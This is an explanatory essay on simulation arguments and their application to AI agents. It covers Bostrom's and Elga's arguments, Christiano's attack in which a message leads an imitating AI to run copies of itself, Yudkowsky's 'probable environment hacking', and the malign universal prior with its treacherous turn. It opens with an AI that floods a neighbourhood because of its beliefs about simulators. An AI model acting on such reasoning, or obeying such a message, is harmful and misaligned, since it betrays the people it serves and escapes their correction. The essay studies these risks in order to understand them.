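# Simulation arguments and the influence of simulated copies on an agent's behaviour

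## Simulation arguments and learning agents: the background

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that someone in a larger world is computing an agent and everything around it. The usual argument for taking it seriously is that if simulated minds of some kind greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, a mind of that kind should suspect that it is simulated. Philosophers have mostly applied such arguments to humans. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety apply them to machines, because a machine that suspects it is in a simulation may begin to act for the benefit of whoever runs the simulation, even if the suspicion is false.

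Suppose that an AI system has managed a city's water supply well for ten years. From its general knowledge, it comes to believe that somebody is running 999 simulated copies of it, each with exactly the readings that the original receives. It also comes to believe that these simulators will reward any copy that opens a certain sluice tonight. It cannot tell from its readings whether it is the original or a copy. It puts the chance that it is the original at one in a thousand, and it opens the sluice. If it is the original, a neighbourhood in the unsimulated world floods. The system's own reasoning about the simulators led it to open the sluice, without anyone breaking into it or sending it a message.

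Every step of that story is open to dispute. Philosophers have examined the first steps most thoroughly: why an agent should think that simulated minds outnumber unsimulated ones, and why those numbers should determine how strongly it believes anything about itself.

### Bostrom's argument

Most later work starts from a paper that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. It concerns "posthuman" civilisations, meaning ones that have built the technologies we can already see to be physically possible, powerful simulation included. Such a civilisation could run ancestor simulations: simulations of its own history, detailed enough that the simulated brains have conscious experiences. Bostrom does not conclude that we live in one. He concludes that at least one of the following is true:

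1. The human species is very likely to die out before it reaches a posthuman stage.
2. Hardly any posthuman civilisations care to run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The reasoning goes through a fraction. Let p be the share of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Then the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

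f = pNH / (pNH + H) = pN / (pN + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in ten becomes posthuman, and one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations and runs a million. The average N across all posthuman civilisations is then 10,000, so pN is 1,000 and f is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. The fraction f is small only if pN is well below one. Bostrom holds that a mature civilisation could run astronomical numbers of simulations using a tiny fraction of its resources, so pN will be that small only if nearly all civilisations go extinct before becoming posthuman or nearly all posthuman civilisations lack interest in running simulations.

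The fraction describes a population and doesn't by itself determine what one member should believe. Bostrom connects the two with an indifference principle, which he calls "bland": if a fraction f of the people with experiences like mine are simulated, and I have no other information about which of them I am, then my credence (degree of belief) that I am simulated should be f. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, compares this with a smoker who knows that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer. If he knows nothing else relevant, he should put his own chance at one in fifteen.

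Bostrom's credence is much lower than 99.9%, because he takes extinction and lack of interest seriously. Thomas interprets it as roughly a third. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the journal *Analysis*, puts it at about 20%.

*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrects a mistake in the formula, eight years after it was first printed. H is an average over all civilisations, but the simulations cover only the histories of civilisations that became posthuman. If those civilisations had unusually small populations before the posthuman stage, the formula overstates f. For example, a universe might contain two civilisations. In one, 900 people live without becoming posthuman. In the other, 100 people live before the posthuman stage, and their descendants run one simulation of that history. The formula gives one third, but the true fraction is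 100 simulated people out of 1,100, or about 9%.

Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first adds the assumption that the populations of simulating and non-simulating civilisations do not differ by an astronomical factor. Their proof needs only a limit of a million, which they think is generous. If simulating civilisations typically held 100 billion people beforehand, the others would need to average over 100 million billion to exceed that limit. At a steady population of 20 billion, that would take about 100 million years without becoming posthuman. The second repair uses what we know about our place in history. It ranks everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history that reaches that point and has enough births contains exactly one person with rank one billion, however long it continues, so whoever holds that rank can count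 histories and ignore the difference in populations.

### Can the argument survive its own conclusion?

The patch does not address a deeper objection. We estimate how many simulations a civilisation could run from the physics and computers around us. If we live in a simulation, that physics and those computers are simulated too, and are poor evidence about the world where the simulators live. So as the argument becomes more convincing, we have less reason to believe its main premise. Thomas credits versions of this objection to the philosophers Birch and Crawford, who both published in 2013. He accepts that it seriously weakens the classic form of the argument, which depends on our being confident that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones.

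Thomas repairs the argument by requiring only an estimate made on the assumption that we are *not* simulated. On that assumption, our evidence about physics and computing is sound, and we can use it to estimate the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people. Thomas shows that the odds of our being simulated are then at least as great as the *expected* ratio, even when the most likely ratio is zero. In his example, if I am unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like me and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. "No simulations, and I am unsimulated" is therefore nine times as likely as "many simulations, and I am unsimulated". By the indifference principle, "many simulations, and I am simulated" is a hundred times as likely as "many simulations, and I am unsimulated". The three possibilities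 have weights of 9, 100 and 1 respectively, so the odds that I am simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1.

This unsettling result, which starts from only a 10% chance, depends on what Thomas calls the reference class, the group of people within which he takes the ratio (for him, roughly, those living on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth). If I define the group by everything I know about myself, hardly any simulated people will fit it, so the expected ratio drops. If I define it loosely, I leave out things I know about myself that might show I am unsimulated. The age and emptiness of the universe might be such evidence, since a simulator could save effort by faking the empty parts. Thomas thinks he can answer this, for instance by counting only how things *appear* as evidence, but he says he lacks a compelling argument for one of his main replies.

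Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, offers another way out by separating simulation arguments that rely on empirical claims, such as how much computing power advanced civilisations would have, from those that do not. He judges the second kind to be better and forceful in their own right, though they raise further complications. One such argument compares whole stories about the world. Someone who believes that people like us will run countless simulations of people roughly like us should give some weight to a very similar story, in which one of those simulations contains exactly what we see. Our observations fit both stories equally well, so any difference in their probability must come from how plausible each was before we looked, and it is hard to see why the story in which we are not simulated should have been far more plausible.

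### Dr. Evil

Bostrom's simulated people resemble us only in a general way, while the copies of the water system in the opening case have exactly the same evidence as the system itself. This gives the system what philosophers call self-locating uncertainty. An agent may know everything about what the world contains and still not know which of several instances with the same evidence it is.

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) introduced the standard case. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth, when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup. Dup is in a replica of the battlestation, has the same experiences as Dr. Evil and is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well; otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil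 knows that the Force never lies. Elga asks whether Dr. Evil should surrender.

Elga answers yes. His controversial claim is that Dr. Evil should divide his belief evenly between being Dr. Evil and being Dup. Remembering being Dr. Evil doesn't settle which one he is, because he knows that Dup has the same memories. Elga compares him with a man locked overnight in the boot of his car, who will wake at one o'clock and again at two, having forgotten the first waking. When the man wakes, he can't infer the time from having no memory of an earlier waking, because he would have none at two o'clock either.

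The even split needs a separate argument, and Elga gives one using a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Researchers toss the coin while a man named Al sleeps, and they duplicate him whichever way it lands. When Al wakes, there are four possibilities: heads and he is Al, heads and he is the duplicate, tails and he is Al, or tails and he is the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe.

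- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al, since the duplication went ahead regardless of the toss.
- It should also be 10% if he learns "either heads and I am Al, or tails and I am the duplicate".

The last two claims together imply that "tails and I am Al" is exactly as probable as "tails and I am the duplicate". Tails has a total probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. For heads to have a probability of 10% given that he is Al, "heads and I am Al" must be 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate". Al's credence that he is Al is therefore 45% + 5%, or 50%.

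The argument depends on the third claim. To support it, Elga changes the story so that only one of the two men ever wakes, Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, while the other stays in a coma. He says that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin. If waking with Al's memories were good reason to believe "I am Al, so it was heads", then whoever woke would be confident of heads, even though the coin lands heads only one time in ten. That does seem wrong. Yet a man who already thought he was more likely to be Al than the duplicate would treat his waking as some evidence for heads. Insisting that it is no evidence therefore comes close to assuming what Elga set out to prove, that the man is equally likely to be either one.

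Weatherson attacked the principle more broadly the following year in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* He argues that indifference principles normally confuse risk with uncertainty. Someone facing a fair coin toss knows the chances, but someone who has no idea which of two people he is may not be able to name any chance, and if he says 50% he claims knowledge he lacks. Weatherson adds that such principles tend to become incoherent in paradoxical cases, and he criticizes Elga's notion of evidence. A reader can accept much of this and still think Dr. Evil is in trouble, because to hold out he needs to be *confident* that he is the original, and he can't be if he has no idea which one he is.

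Elga applies the principle only to instances that the agent believes exist in the same world, in states the agent cannot tell apart from the inside. The principle does not require anyone to give even odds to being a brain in a vat, because that hypothesis is about a different world, and Elga thinks people may reasonably dismiss it. He illustrates the distinction with a story from the philosopher Hartry Field. A maintenance man dusting brains in vats notices that the program feeding them is labelled as the experience of a maintenance man dusting brains in vats. He has reason to worry that he is one of those brains, since they exist in his own world.

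Thomas argues that someone who discovers a secret laboratory running quadrillions of simulated worlds need not think it more likely that he is simulated himself. Suppose that people in the unsimulated world run 100 simulations, the inhabitants of each run 100 more, and the inhabitants of those run none. Then 99% of worlds contain no simulations, so seeing some is evidence of being closer to the unsimulated world. Thomas concedes that this may change if the laboratory is running duplicates of the person who finds it. That is unlikely for a human, but a computer program is much easier to duplicate, at least for anyone who has the code and can record or predict its inputs.

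### What a learning agent believes and does

A learning agent takes in observations, revises its expectations to fit them, and chooses actions based on those expectations. Its *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. As data arrive, hypotheses that predicted them become more probable relative to those that did not, while hypotheses that predicted exactly the same data keep the same relative probability. This makes the prior especially important in simulation arguments, because the original agent and its simulated copies receive the same data by design. Until a simulator intervenes, no observation can help the agent tell whether it is the original or a copy, so its belief about this depends entirely on its prior.

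Theorists most often discuss the prior devised by the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It weights every computer program that could have produced the data so far by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose the data are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for 999 digits. One program prints the alternating pattern forever. Another prints it for a thousand digits and then prints only ones, and is ten bits longer because it has to store the position at which it switches. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two candidates, the agent would bet at odds of 1,024 to 1 that the pattern continues past the thousandth digit, but it could not rule out the longer program beforehand.

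People call this the universal prior. It is an idealisation that no machine can compute exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet ever will. Program length also depends on the programming language. Changing languages alters lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. The universal prior is useful because it makes "prefer the simpler explanation" precise enough to argue about. Some of the arguments concern *malign hypotheses*, which predict well until a chosen moment because agents inside them want to influence whoever relies on the predictions. The universal prior assigns weight by program length, so an agent using it need not split its belief evenly between copies in the way Elga recommends.

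What Dr. Evil should do depends on both his evenly split belief and how an agent ought to choose. Three theories of choice matter for the arguments about simulated copies.

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should choose the act whose effects it expects to be best. Dr. Evil would therefore weigh an even chance that surrendering will save him from torture against an even chance that it will mean abandoning a plan that would have worked.

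Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should take the act it would be most glad to learn it had taken, whether or not that act causes the good outcome. Since Dup reasons just as Dr. Evil does, each can treat his own surrender as excellent evidence that the other is surrendering too.

Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it received its evidence, counting every instance that follows the policy. If Dr. Evil cared about his plan and not at all about duplicates before he received any message, he would have chosen never to surrender. Under the theory, he should stick to that policy now, whether he is the original or a duplicate.

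Elga's paper contains a precursor of the updateless answer. Elga imagines Dr. Evil reasoning in advance that he does not care what happens to duplicates and ought to remain certain that he is the original. Elga rejects this as a view about what to believe, but his argument does not settle whether Dr. Evil might do well to adopt it as a rule for how to act.

### Simulators with and without designs on the original

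Bostrom's posthuman civilisations run ancestor simulations for their own reasons, perhaps on a whim, and want nothing in particular from the people who wonder whether they are inside one. In a reply printed in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), Bostrom says the simulation hypothesis perhaps has little practical import to begin with. He says that getting further requires thinking about what motives advanced civilisations would have for creating simulations, and that one should be diffident about this without quite despairing.

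Simulators of this sort can still affect an agent's behaviour by accident. Thomas quotes a 2006 argument by Jenkins that simulators would want to avoid nested simulations, so they would probably end each simulation around the time its inhabitants learned to build their own. Jenkins concluded that planning beyond that date would be futile. An agent that believed this might neglect the distant future.

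The Philosophy Defense Force builds Dup only to influence Dr. Evil. It can't reach the battlestation, but it can affect Dr. Evil's reasoning by tying Dup's reward and punishment to one decision. In Elga's story, the Force also has to send Dr. Evil a message. If he worked out without one that somebody would do this to a copy of him, he would be under *acausal influence*, which works only through the target's reasoning about the influencer, with no signal between them. The water system yielded to this kind of influence.

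Simulators with a goal will also choose whom to copy. Thomas (2024), in the journal version of *Simulation Expectation*, mentions the idea that important or interesting lives are simulated disproportionately often, so a dull life would be evidence of being real. Like Bostrom, he gives the idea little weight for ordinary people, who might well appear as background in someone else's simulation. The idea is more plausible for an AI about to make a decision that outsiders badly want to influence, because that decision is the reason for running the copies.

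The number of copies then depends on what other people do. Elga notes that Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation beforehand with hundreds of brains in vats, each in a state matching his own and each facing torture if it surrendered. On reading the message, he would then have concluded that he was probably one of those brains and refused to surrender. The Force could have pre-empted this by creating thousands of brains that faced torture if they did *not* surrender, and he could have responded with millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth should depend on such a "brain race", but he does not give up the principle that leads to it.

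## The case that simulated copies can change what an agent does

Dr. Evil surrenders because he is afraid of torture. In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, last revised in February 2016, Paul Christiano argued that even an AI system that feared nothing, and only ever did what its user would have done, would be vulnerable to that kind of pressure. Christiano is a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control. His example involves only a computer and a message, with no threats or advanced civilisation.

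### An imitator reads a message

Christiano's system, A, carries out tasks by predicting what its user would do and doing the same. Each task has a 1% chance of going to the user instead of A. These cases give "what the user would do" a definite meaning for A, because its prediction is right if it matches what the user does when given the task.

While A is managing the user's computer, it reads a message from an attacker, who tells it to run a program called P. P starts N copies of A, each in exactly A's current state. The copies' situation differs from A's only in that another program, X, makes every decision a human would have made, and X always responds to this message by running P. The attacker adds that there is a small chance that somebody has already compromised the computer in the same way and P is already running.

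A now has to predict what its user would do with the message. The human would throw it away, but inside P, X has taken the human's place and would run the program. The right prediction depends on whether A is the original or a copy, and like Dr. Evil, A can't tell which it is from its memories. Unlike him, A has nothing to gain or lose, so it may run P simply because it is trying to predict accurately.

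A does not need to trust the attacker very far. The copies' existence is partly up to A, since it will create them if it complies. A has to take only the existing attack on trust, and a small suspicion that it is real is enough. A believes in the copies because it remembers reading about them, and one might object that an agent unsure of its own identity shouldn't rely on its memories. Elga answers a similar objection about a Dr. Evil who remembers filling his battlestation with brains in vats. Dr. Evil can trust the memory as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil while doubting that he is the man it happened to. A can treat its memory of the message the same way.

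### Two ways of counting the copies

Let p be the probability that A runs P, and let ε be the probability that an attack is already under way. The probability that somebody runs the copies, one way or the other, is

q = ε + p − εp.

The last term avoids counting twice the cases in which both things happen.

A is an imitator, so if it thinks there is a 30% chance that "the user" would run P, it runs P 30% of the time. The probability p that A runs P must therefore equal A's probability of being a copy. That probability depends on q, which depends on p, so A's willingness to comply is part of its evidence that it is in a simulation.

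Christiano gives two rules that A might use to work out this probability, and mentions that A might not care about simulations at all. He does not solve the equations or try any numbers, but the solutions and figures below follow from his formulas by algebra.

Under the first rule, A compares the expected number of simulated copies, qN, with the one instance outside:

p = qN / (qN + 1).

Putting in the value of q gives a quadratic equation,

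N(1 − ε)p² − [N(1 − 2ε) − 1]p − εN = 0,

which has one positive solution. If ε is very small and there are at least two copies, that solution is close to 1 − 1/N.

Under the second rule, A first asks how likely it is that the copies exist. Supposing that they do, it divides its belief evenly among the N + 1 instances:

p = qN / (N + 1).

When we put in the value of q and multiply out, the terms in Np cancel, leaving

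p = εN / (1 + εN).

Suppose that A thinks there is one chance in a thousand that an attack is already under way, so ε = 0.001. The probability that A runs P is then:

| Number of copies, N | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.90 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000 | about 0.999 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.99999 | about 0.999 |

The choice of rule makes a large difference to p with ten copies, but hardly any with a million. Christiano remarks that both rules put p quite close to 1 once N is greater than 1/ε. This slightly overstates the attacker's chances under the second rule, where N = 1/ε gives only an even chance, and a 99% chance takes 99 times as many copies. Still, running that many may not be hard, because P can run the copies one after another and needs to run each only long enough for it to make one decision.

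A suspicion of one in a thousand can grow to 90% with only ten copies. Suppose A starts out certain that it will refuse. The expected number of copies is then 10 × 0.001, or 0.01, so under the first rule A puts its chance of being a copy at about 1%. But an imitator with that belief would run P 1% of the time, which makes the copies more likely to exist. As A repeatedly takes this into account, its suspicion rises to about 10%, then 50%, then 83%, and settles near 90%.

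The second rule limits the result because A's probability that it is a copy is always a little lower than its probability that copies exist, since A might be the original even if they do. With ten copies, A multiplies its probability that copies exist by 10/11 on each pass, which is enough to hold the result near 1%. With a million copies, the multiplier is almost exactly one, so it barely limits the result.

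The attacker's remark about an existing attack is essential. If A were certain that nobody had compromised the computer, it could consistently refuse under either rule. Its refusal would mean that there are no copies, so A would be the original and would be right to refuse. An agent that matches its actions to its beliefs in this way cannot refuse completely for any positive value of ε.

Christiano says that the discussion applies equally to an approval-directed agent, meaning one that takes whichever action it expects its user to rate most highly. The danger carries over, but the equations need changing because such an agent has no reason to comply some of the time. Suppose it uses the second rule and its user would mind both kinds of mistake equally. If it expects to refuse, its chance of being a copy is below ε, and it should refuse. If it expects to comply, it is almost certainly a copy,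 and it should comply. Either expectation leads the agent to act as it expected, so its behaviour depends heavily on what it expects of itself when it reads the message.

### Why the rules disagree

Both rules are consistent with Elga's principle, since both split A's belief evenly among the instances in any one world. They differ in how strongly A should believe it is in the world that contains the copies. Under the second rule, A's belief in that world is q, however many copies there are. Under the first, A also weights each world by the number of instances of itself in it, so a world with the original and ten copies gets eleven times the weight it would otherwise have.

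The first rule matches the arithmetic of Thomas's repaired simulation argument. Under the second rule, the chance of being simulated in his example would be just under 10%, instead of ten to one in favour.

Each rule has an uncomfortable consequence. The examples here set q at one in a thousand and ignore the effect of A's own choice. Under the first rule, A is about 1% sure that the copies exist if the attacker writes "ten copies", and 99.9% sure if he writes "a million", although the bigger number is no evidence about the security of A's computer. Under the second rule, if there are a million copies in question and A learns for certain that it is the original, it must lower its probability that the copies exist from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, although again it has learned nothing about its computer's security.

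Weatherson would reject the even split that both rules share, which may give philosophers a reason to look for a better theory. The designer of A has a more practical worry, because A's response to the message will depend on the habits of reasoning it picked up in training, whether or not they are correct.

Christiano did not expect the problem to be a "deal-breaker" for systems that imitate or seek approval. He said he would be surprised if it proved central to AI control, because he saw a range of possible fixes and expected evidence of such failures to appear well before they became catastrophic. He also replied to people who took the problem as a sign that many other unforeseen failures must be waiting. He thought it was a poor example of an unforeseen failure, because researchers had found it years and probably decades before any system existed that it could affect catastrophically.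 He added that they knew of only a handful of such failures, most of them similar. This is a reasonable reply about how well researchers can foresee problems, but it doesn't make the attack less effective against a system that reasons as A does.

### Simulators at a distance

The argument does not depend on the message or on A creating the copies itself. Christiano writes that distant people who had learned enough about A's state could run the copies, as could a future civilisation with plenty of computing power. He usually discussed the problem in terms of future civilisations. He credits Patrick LaVictoire with pointing out that the version with program P is easier to grasp, and that the problem is especially likely in systems that train one agent against another, since these already include an adversary.

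Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, generalized the idea in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*. He considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that is too far away to reach us. It can still run many copies of an AI built here, or many AIs that ours would not expect to be able to distinguish from itself. If our AI knows this, the most probable explanation of what it sees may be that it is in one of those simulations. The distant superintelligence decides what is true in the simulations, so it can choose the most probable facts about our AI's surroundings. Yudkowsky calls this "probable environment hacking". He credits Christiano with noticing the security problem and Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general suggestion. Christiano asked Yudkowsky, in a comment on Arbital's version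 of the page, not to name it after him, saying that several other people had almost certainly seen it first.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI designed to "do what I mean". It identifies its programmers as the people who cause the keystrokes it receives, models them, and tries to do what they really want. If it concludes that a simulator most probably causes those keystrokes, its goal of serving whoever is at the keyboard stays the same, but the simulator can decide who that is and what they want.

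He expects the hack to work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI uses "naturalized induction" or something like it to reason about the causes of what it senses. In other words, it regards itself as a physical part of the world, and asks which part of the world is producing its experiences.
2. It expects distant superintelligences to use logical decision theories and to care about what happens in our part of the universe. Logical decision theories are a family that includes updateless decision theory. An agent that follows one chooses as though it were settling the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place, including in other agents' accurate models of it.
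3. Simulators can change what the AI tries to achieve by changing what it believes about its surroundings, as they can with the AI that serves whoever is at the keyboard.

The second condition is the least obvious. A distant superintelligence that cared only about the effects it could physically cause would see no point in running the copies, because nothing that happens inside them can reach us. Our AI could work this out, and would then expect no copies. A superintelligence with a logical decision theory would instead treat its decision to run copies as linked to our AI's prediction of that decision, because an accurate model of an agent that runs copies will show it running them. Our AI would model this reasoning and conclude that the copies probably exist.

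It follows that the immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the distant superintelligence. An AI that wrongly believed in such simulators could go astray even in an otherwise empty universe, and simulators that did exist would not change the behaviour of an AI that never thought about them. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* says there is no danger from this source to the extent that an agent cannot model a dangerous mind or consider logical decision theories.

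The same page distinguishes probable environment hacking from blackmail. In blackmail, an AI might imagine a distant agent that will do something terrible unless the AI rewrites its own goals, and might give in even if it has no doubt about where it is. Probable environment hacking works only through the AI's doubt about where it is, and the simulator need not threaten anything.

A simulator would do all this because it could gain so much. Yudkowsky's superintelligence might gain control of the whole future of an AI like ours, out to the farthest places that events here can ever affect, and simulating the AI's early days would take few resources by comparison. If each attempt uses resources worth a billionth of that future and one attempt in a million succeeds, the simulator gets back, on average, a thousand times what it used. Yudkowsky points out that it would do even better by making our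 AI *expect* the copies without running any.

Whether a future civilisation's lack of contact with A changes the numbers much depends on the rule for counting copies. Christiano thought it would not, which is right under the first rule, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million copies still makes A about 99.9% sure that it is one of them. Under the second rule, A's suspicion can't be higher than the chance that somebody runs the copies, so it stays at about 0.1%. The second rule gave a high answer for program P only because A's own readiness to comply made the copies more likely to exist.

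Even at a distance, A's compliance can again make copies more likely if the simulators can tell which AIs would give in and run copies of those. They have good reason to select this way, since they would waste money running copies of an AI known to refuse. Enough copies will raise the answer under both rules.

Yudkowsky's main advice for now is to build AIs that don't think about distant superintelligences at all, unless we would trust the AI to act with full autonomy. He admits that this is awkward, because a sufficiently advanced AI would naturally consider aliens when it wondered, for example, why we have never seen any. Christiano replied that if humans can imagine such scenarios, trying to stop sophisticated AI systems from considering them is pretty futile, but he was more optimistic about straightforward ways of preventing the harm. Christiano's position seems stronger, at least for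 a system that reads what people write, since it could come across this discussion.

### Would the belief be a mistake?

Yudkowsky also recommends giving people some check on the AI that does not depend on its theory of the wider world, such as a switch whose position the AI senses directly. A distant superintelligence may influence what the AI believes about its programmers, but the people in the room can still flip the switch.

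Whether such corrections would be enough depends on how strongly the AI believes it is in a simulation. In *We can imagine two regimes*, a comment on Yudkowsky's page, Christiano (2015) distinguished a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a small number of mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations, and people can limit the total damage by correcting each one. Christiano still considered this a very hard constraint on the design, because every prediction system might make the same mistake at the same moment, and the mistakes would continue until a human stepped in. But he thought engineers would face similar constraints for many less exotic reasons.

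In the strong regime, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano thought this would be dire, but he called it a failure of learning, because by the hundredth time the AI wrongly predicted that it was in a simulation, it should have learned the general principle that it isn't in one.

The AI does need to learn the *general* principle. When the human throws the message away, A can conclude that it was not in a simulation where X handles this message. It can't rule out a simulator who plans to interfere tomorrow, because that hypothesis predicted today's events just as well. An agent that rejects only the hypotheses it has seen fail might make a new mistake for every moment at which a simulator could begin to interfere. To do what Christiano hopes, it has to notice the pattern and lower its belief in all hypotheses of this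 kind.

Yudkowsky questioned whether this would be an error. If distant superintelligences could take over an AI only when it correctly predicted that they were running millions of copies of it, he would expect them to run the copies. Simulating an AI at this early stage takes very few resources. Pretending to simulate it would take even fewer, but an AI with a good enough model of the simulators would not be fooled. Methods that remove only false beliefs are therefore not enough, because a distant superintelligence can make the belief true.

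This reply also weakens the hope that the AI will learn from its corrections. Simulators could start their copies from the AI's latest state, including its memories of a hundred corrections. Since every copy would have those memories, they would not help the AI tell which instance it was. Christiano's own post describes a related worry, that an attacker might simulate the AI's entire training instead of a single decision.

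This is harder for simulators to achieve than it may sound, because they must either know a great deal about the AI or rely on its inability to tell itself apart from their approximations. Human simulators may fail. On the companion website to a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* dismisses a proposal to make an AI doubt that it has left its test environment, arguing that the AI would have many ways to find out. A superintelligent simulator would presumably leave fewer clues.

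Suppose, though, that the simulators succeed, and that a million copies and one original are all 99.9999% confident that they are simulated. Across all the instances, the belief is about as accurate as a belief can be, since a million are right and only one is wrong. But the one that is wrong is the original, and because its actions affect us, the mistake is disastrous in the unsimulated world. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth describes the intuition, on Yudkowsky's side of this question, that if an ideal reasoner takes the simulators seriously, then we should too, and it is "not really an attack at all". He later changed his mind somewhat. Even someone who agreed that the AI's belief was reasonable could want to stop the AI from acting on it in the unsimulated world.

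Christiano answered that calling such beliefs true or false "seems to be presupposing too much philosophically". In his view, the critical failure of learning is to start from a uniform prior over observers, which treats oneself as equally likely to be any of the instances. He pointed out that AIXI does not do this. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a version of the universal prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of the predictors it considers reject the simulation argument, and some of those are quite simple. Under that prior, a predictor that treats the AI as the original keeps its starting weight however many copies the simulators run. If it is twenty bits longer than its best rival, it starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight. But if an agent spreads its belief evenly over observers, its belief that it is the original falls by roughly a factor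 of ten each time the simulators multiply the copies by ten.

A floor of one in a million would give the AI something to learn from, provided that its corrections count against the simulation hypotheses and don't merely postpone when they predict interference. It would not prevent the first mistake, or even the tenth. Christiano thought that existing learning techniques probably wouldn't accept the simulation argument with extreme confidence either. He left open whether AIXI itself would put the probability of being in a simulation at 50%, 99.999% or some other figure.

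## The case that a simulation can be the simplest explanation of an agent's data

An attacker who wants to fool the imitator A does better the more copies he runs. An agent that used the universal prior would weight each explanation of its data by the length of the program that produces the data, not by the number of copies. Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that such an agent would still be in danger. A short program can compute a whole world, and some of those worlds contain simulators. A program that takes its output from what the simulators do may be shorter than any program that describes the agent's actual surroundings. If so, the agent will believe it is simulated, even if the simulators run only one copy of it.

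Christiano (2011) had already described related problems in *Hazards for formal specifications*, which considers attempts to define a human being mathematically. An outsider who can alter the person's surroundings may control the results without the person noticing. The person may also work out that somebody is trying to model them, and change their behaviour to influence the modeller. Changing the measure of complexity might solve some of these problems, but probably not all of them.

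### From a simple world to a false prediction

In Christiano's example, we build a camera for an AI system and record a long sequence of bits from it. We then use the universal prior to predict the next bits, and base economically important decisions on the predictions. We would like the prior to favour a program that computes our universe from its laws and reads off the bits at the camera's location, but Christiano gives reasons to expect a competing program.

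Very little code may be enough to produce a world with living things in it. Christiano expected that a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with only two to four internal states could probably do it. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, made a rough estimate using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each tick depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In code-shortening competitions, programmers have written the rules in as few as six bytes. Xu allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern and two for a way of reading bits out of the grid, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The eight bytes are a guess. One known pattern of ten cells grows forever, and one of twelve cells copies itself in a variant of the game, but neither is close to being intelligent. Xu's range for the total is 10 to 1,000 bytes, which allows for a large error in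 the guess.

Christiano expects that life in such a world, given enough time, will spread through most of it and work out its physics completely. The inhabitants would then know that their world has a short description, and that their own behaviour therefore carries weight in the universal prior. Some of them may want to use this influence. Xu imagines somebody in another universe who uses the prior's predictions to decide which program to write and run next. By influencing those predictions, the inhabitants could get a program with their own values run in a universe they can never visit.

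Few civilisations need to care enough to make the attempt. If only one in a thousand does, the hypothesis becomes about ten bits longer, since 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. A civilisation reluctant to spend resources on the project could hold a lottery with a 1% chance of going ahead, which would add about seven bits. The program that computes this civilisation carries weight in the universal prior even if nobody runs it.

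A program that computes a world must also specify where in that world to read its output, and the inhabitants have to guess the location. Xu describes a program that computes our universe and then, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could control what it prints by moving iron, but that rule takes many bits to state, so doing this would gain us almost nothing. Inhabitants can instead look for shorter rules and write the same message in many places at once. In a Game of Life, they might choose the cells that were alive at the start. Christiano suggests giant patterns of star-sized clumps of matter, or the most energetic events in the universe. For the sake of argument, he supposes that one reading rule in 2^1000 picks out a particular camera on Earth, and that one in 2^600 picks out the most energetic events. Critics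 object that the inhabitants could never find out which rule applies to them.

The inhabitants also have to decide whose data to reproduce. With enough computing power, they can simulate vast numbers of other worlds and look for people who are using a universal prior to make an important decision. Each programming language has its own universal prior, and the inhabitants' world has a short description in some languages and a long one in others. They can ignore anyone whose language gives their world little weight. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable language, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough. By ignoring everything else, the inhabitants can put between a billion and a trillion times as much of their predictive effort into the cases they care about, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits. Writers call this the *anthropic update*.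 It comes from assuming that somebody is using the prior for something that matters, which the universal prior itself does not assume.

The inhabitants then write out exactly the data the camera will record. Their program predicts as well as the true one, so the data don't favour either. At a moment they choose, they write something else, which is usually called a *treacherous turn*. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case where a false prediction could do harm for a long time. A person will think for a year in a sealed room, and the users ask today what the person will say at the end. If the users act on the prediction at once, they do so a year before they can check it.

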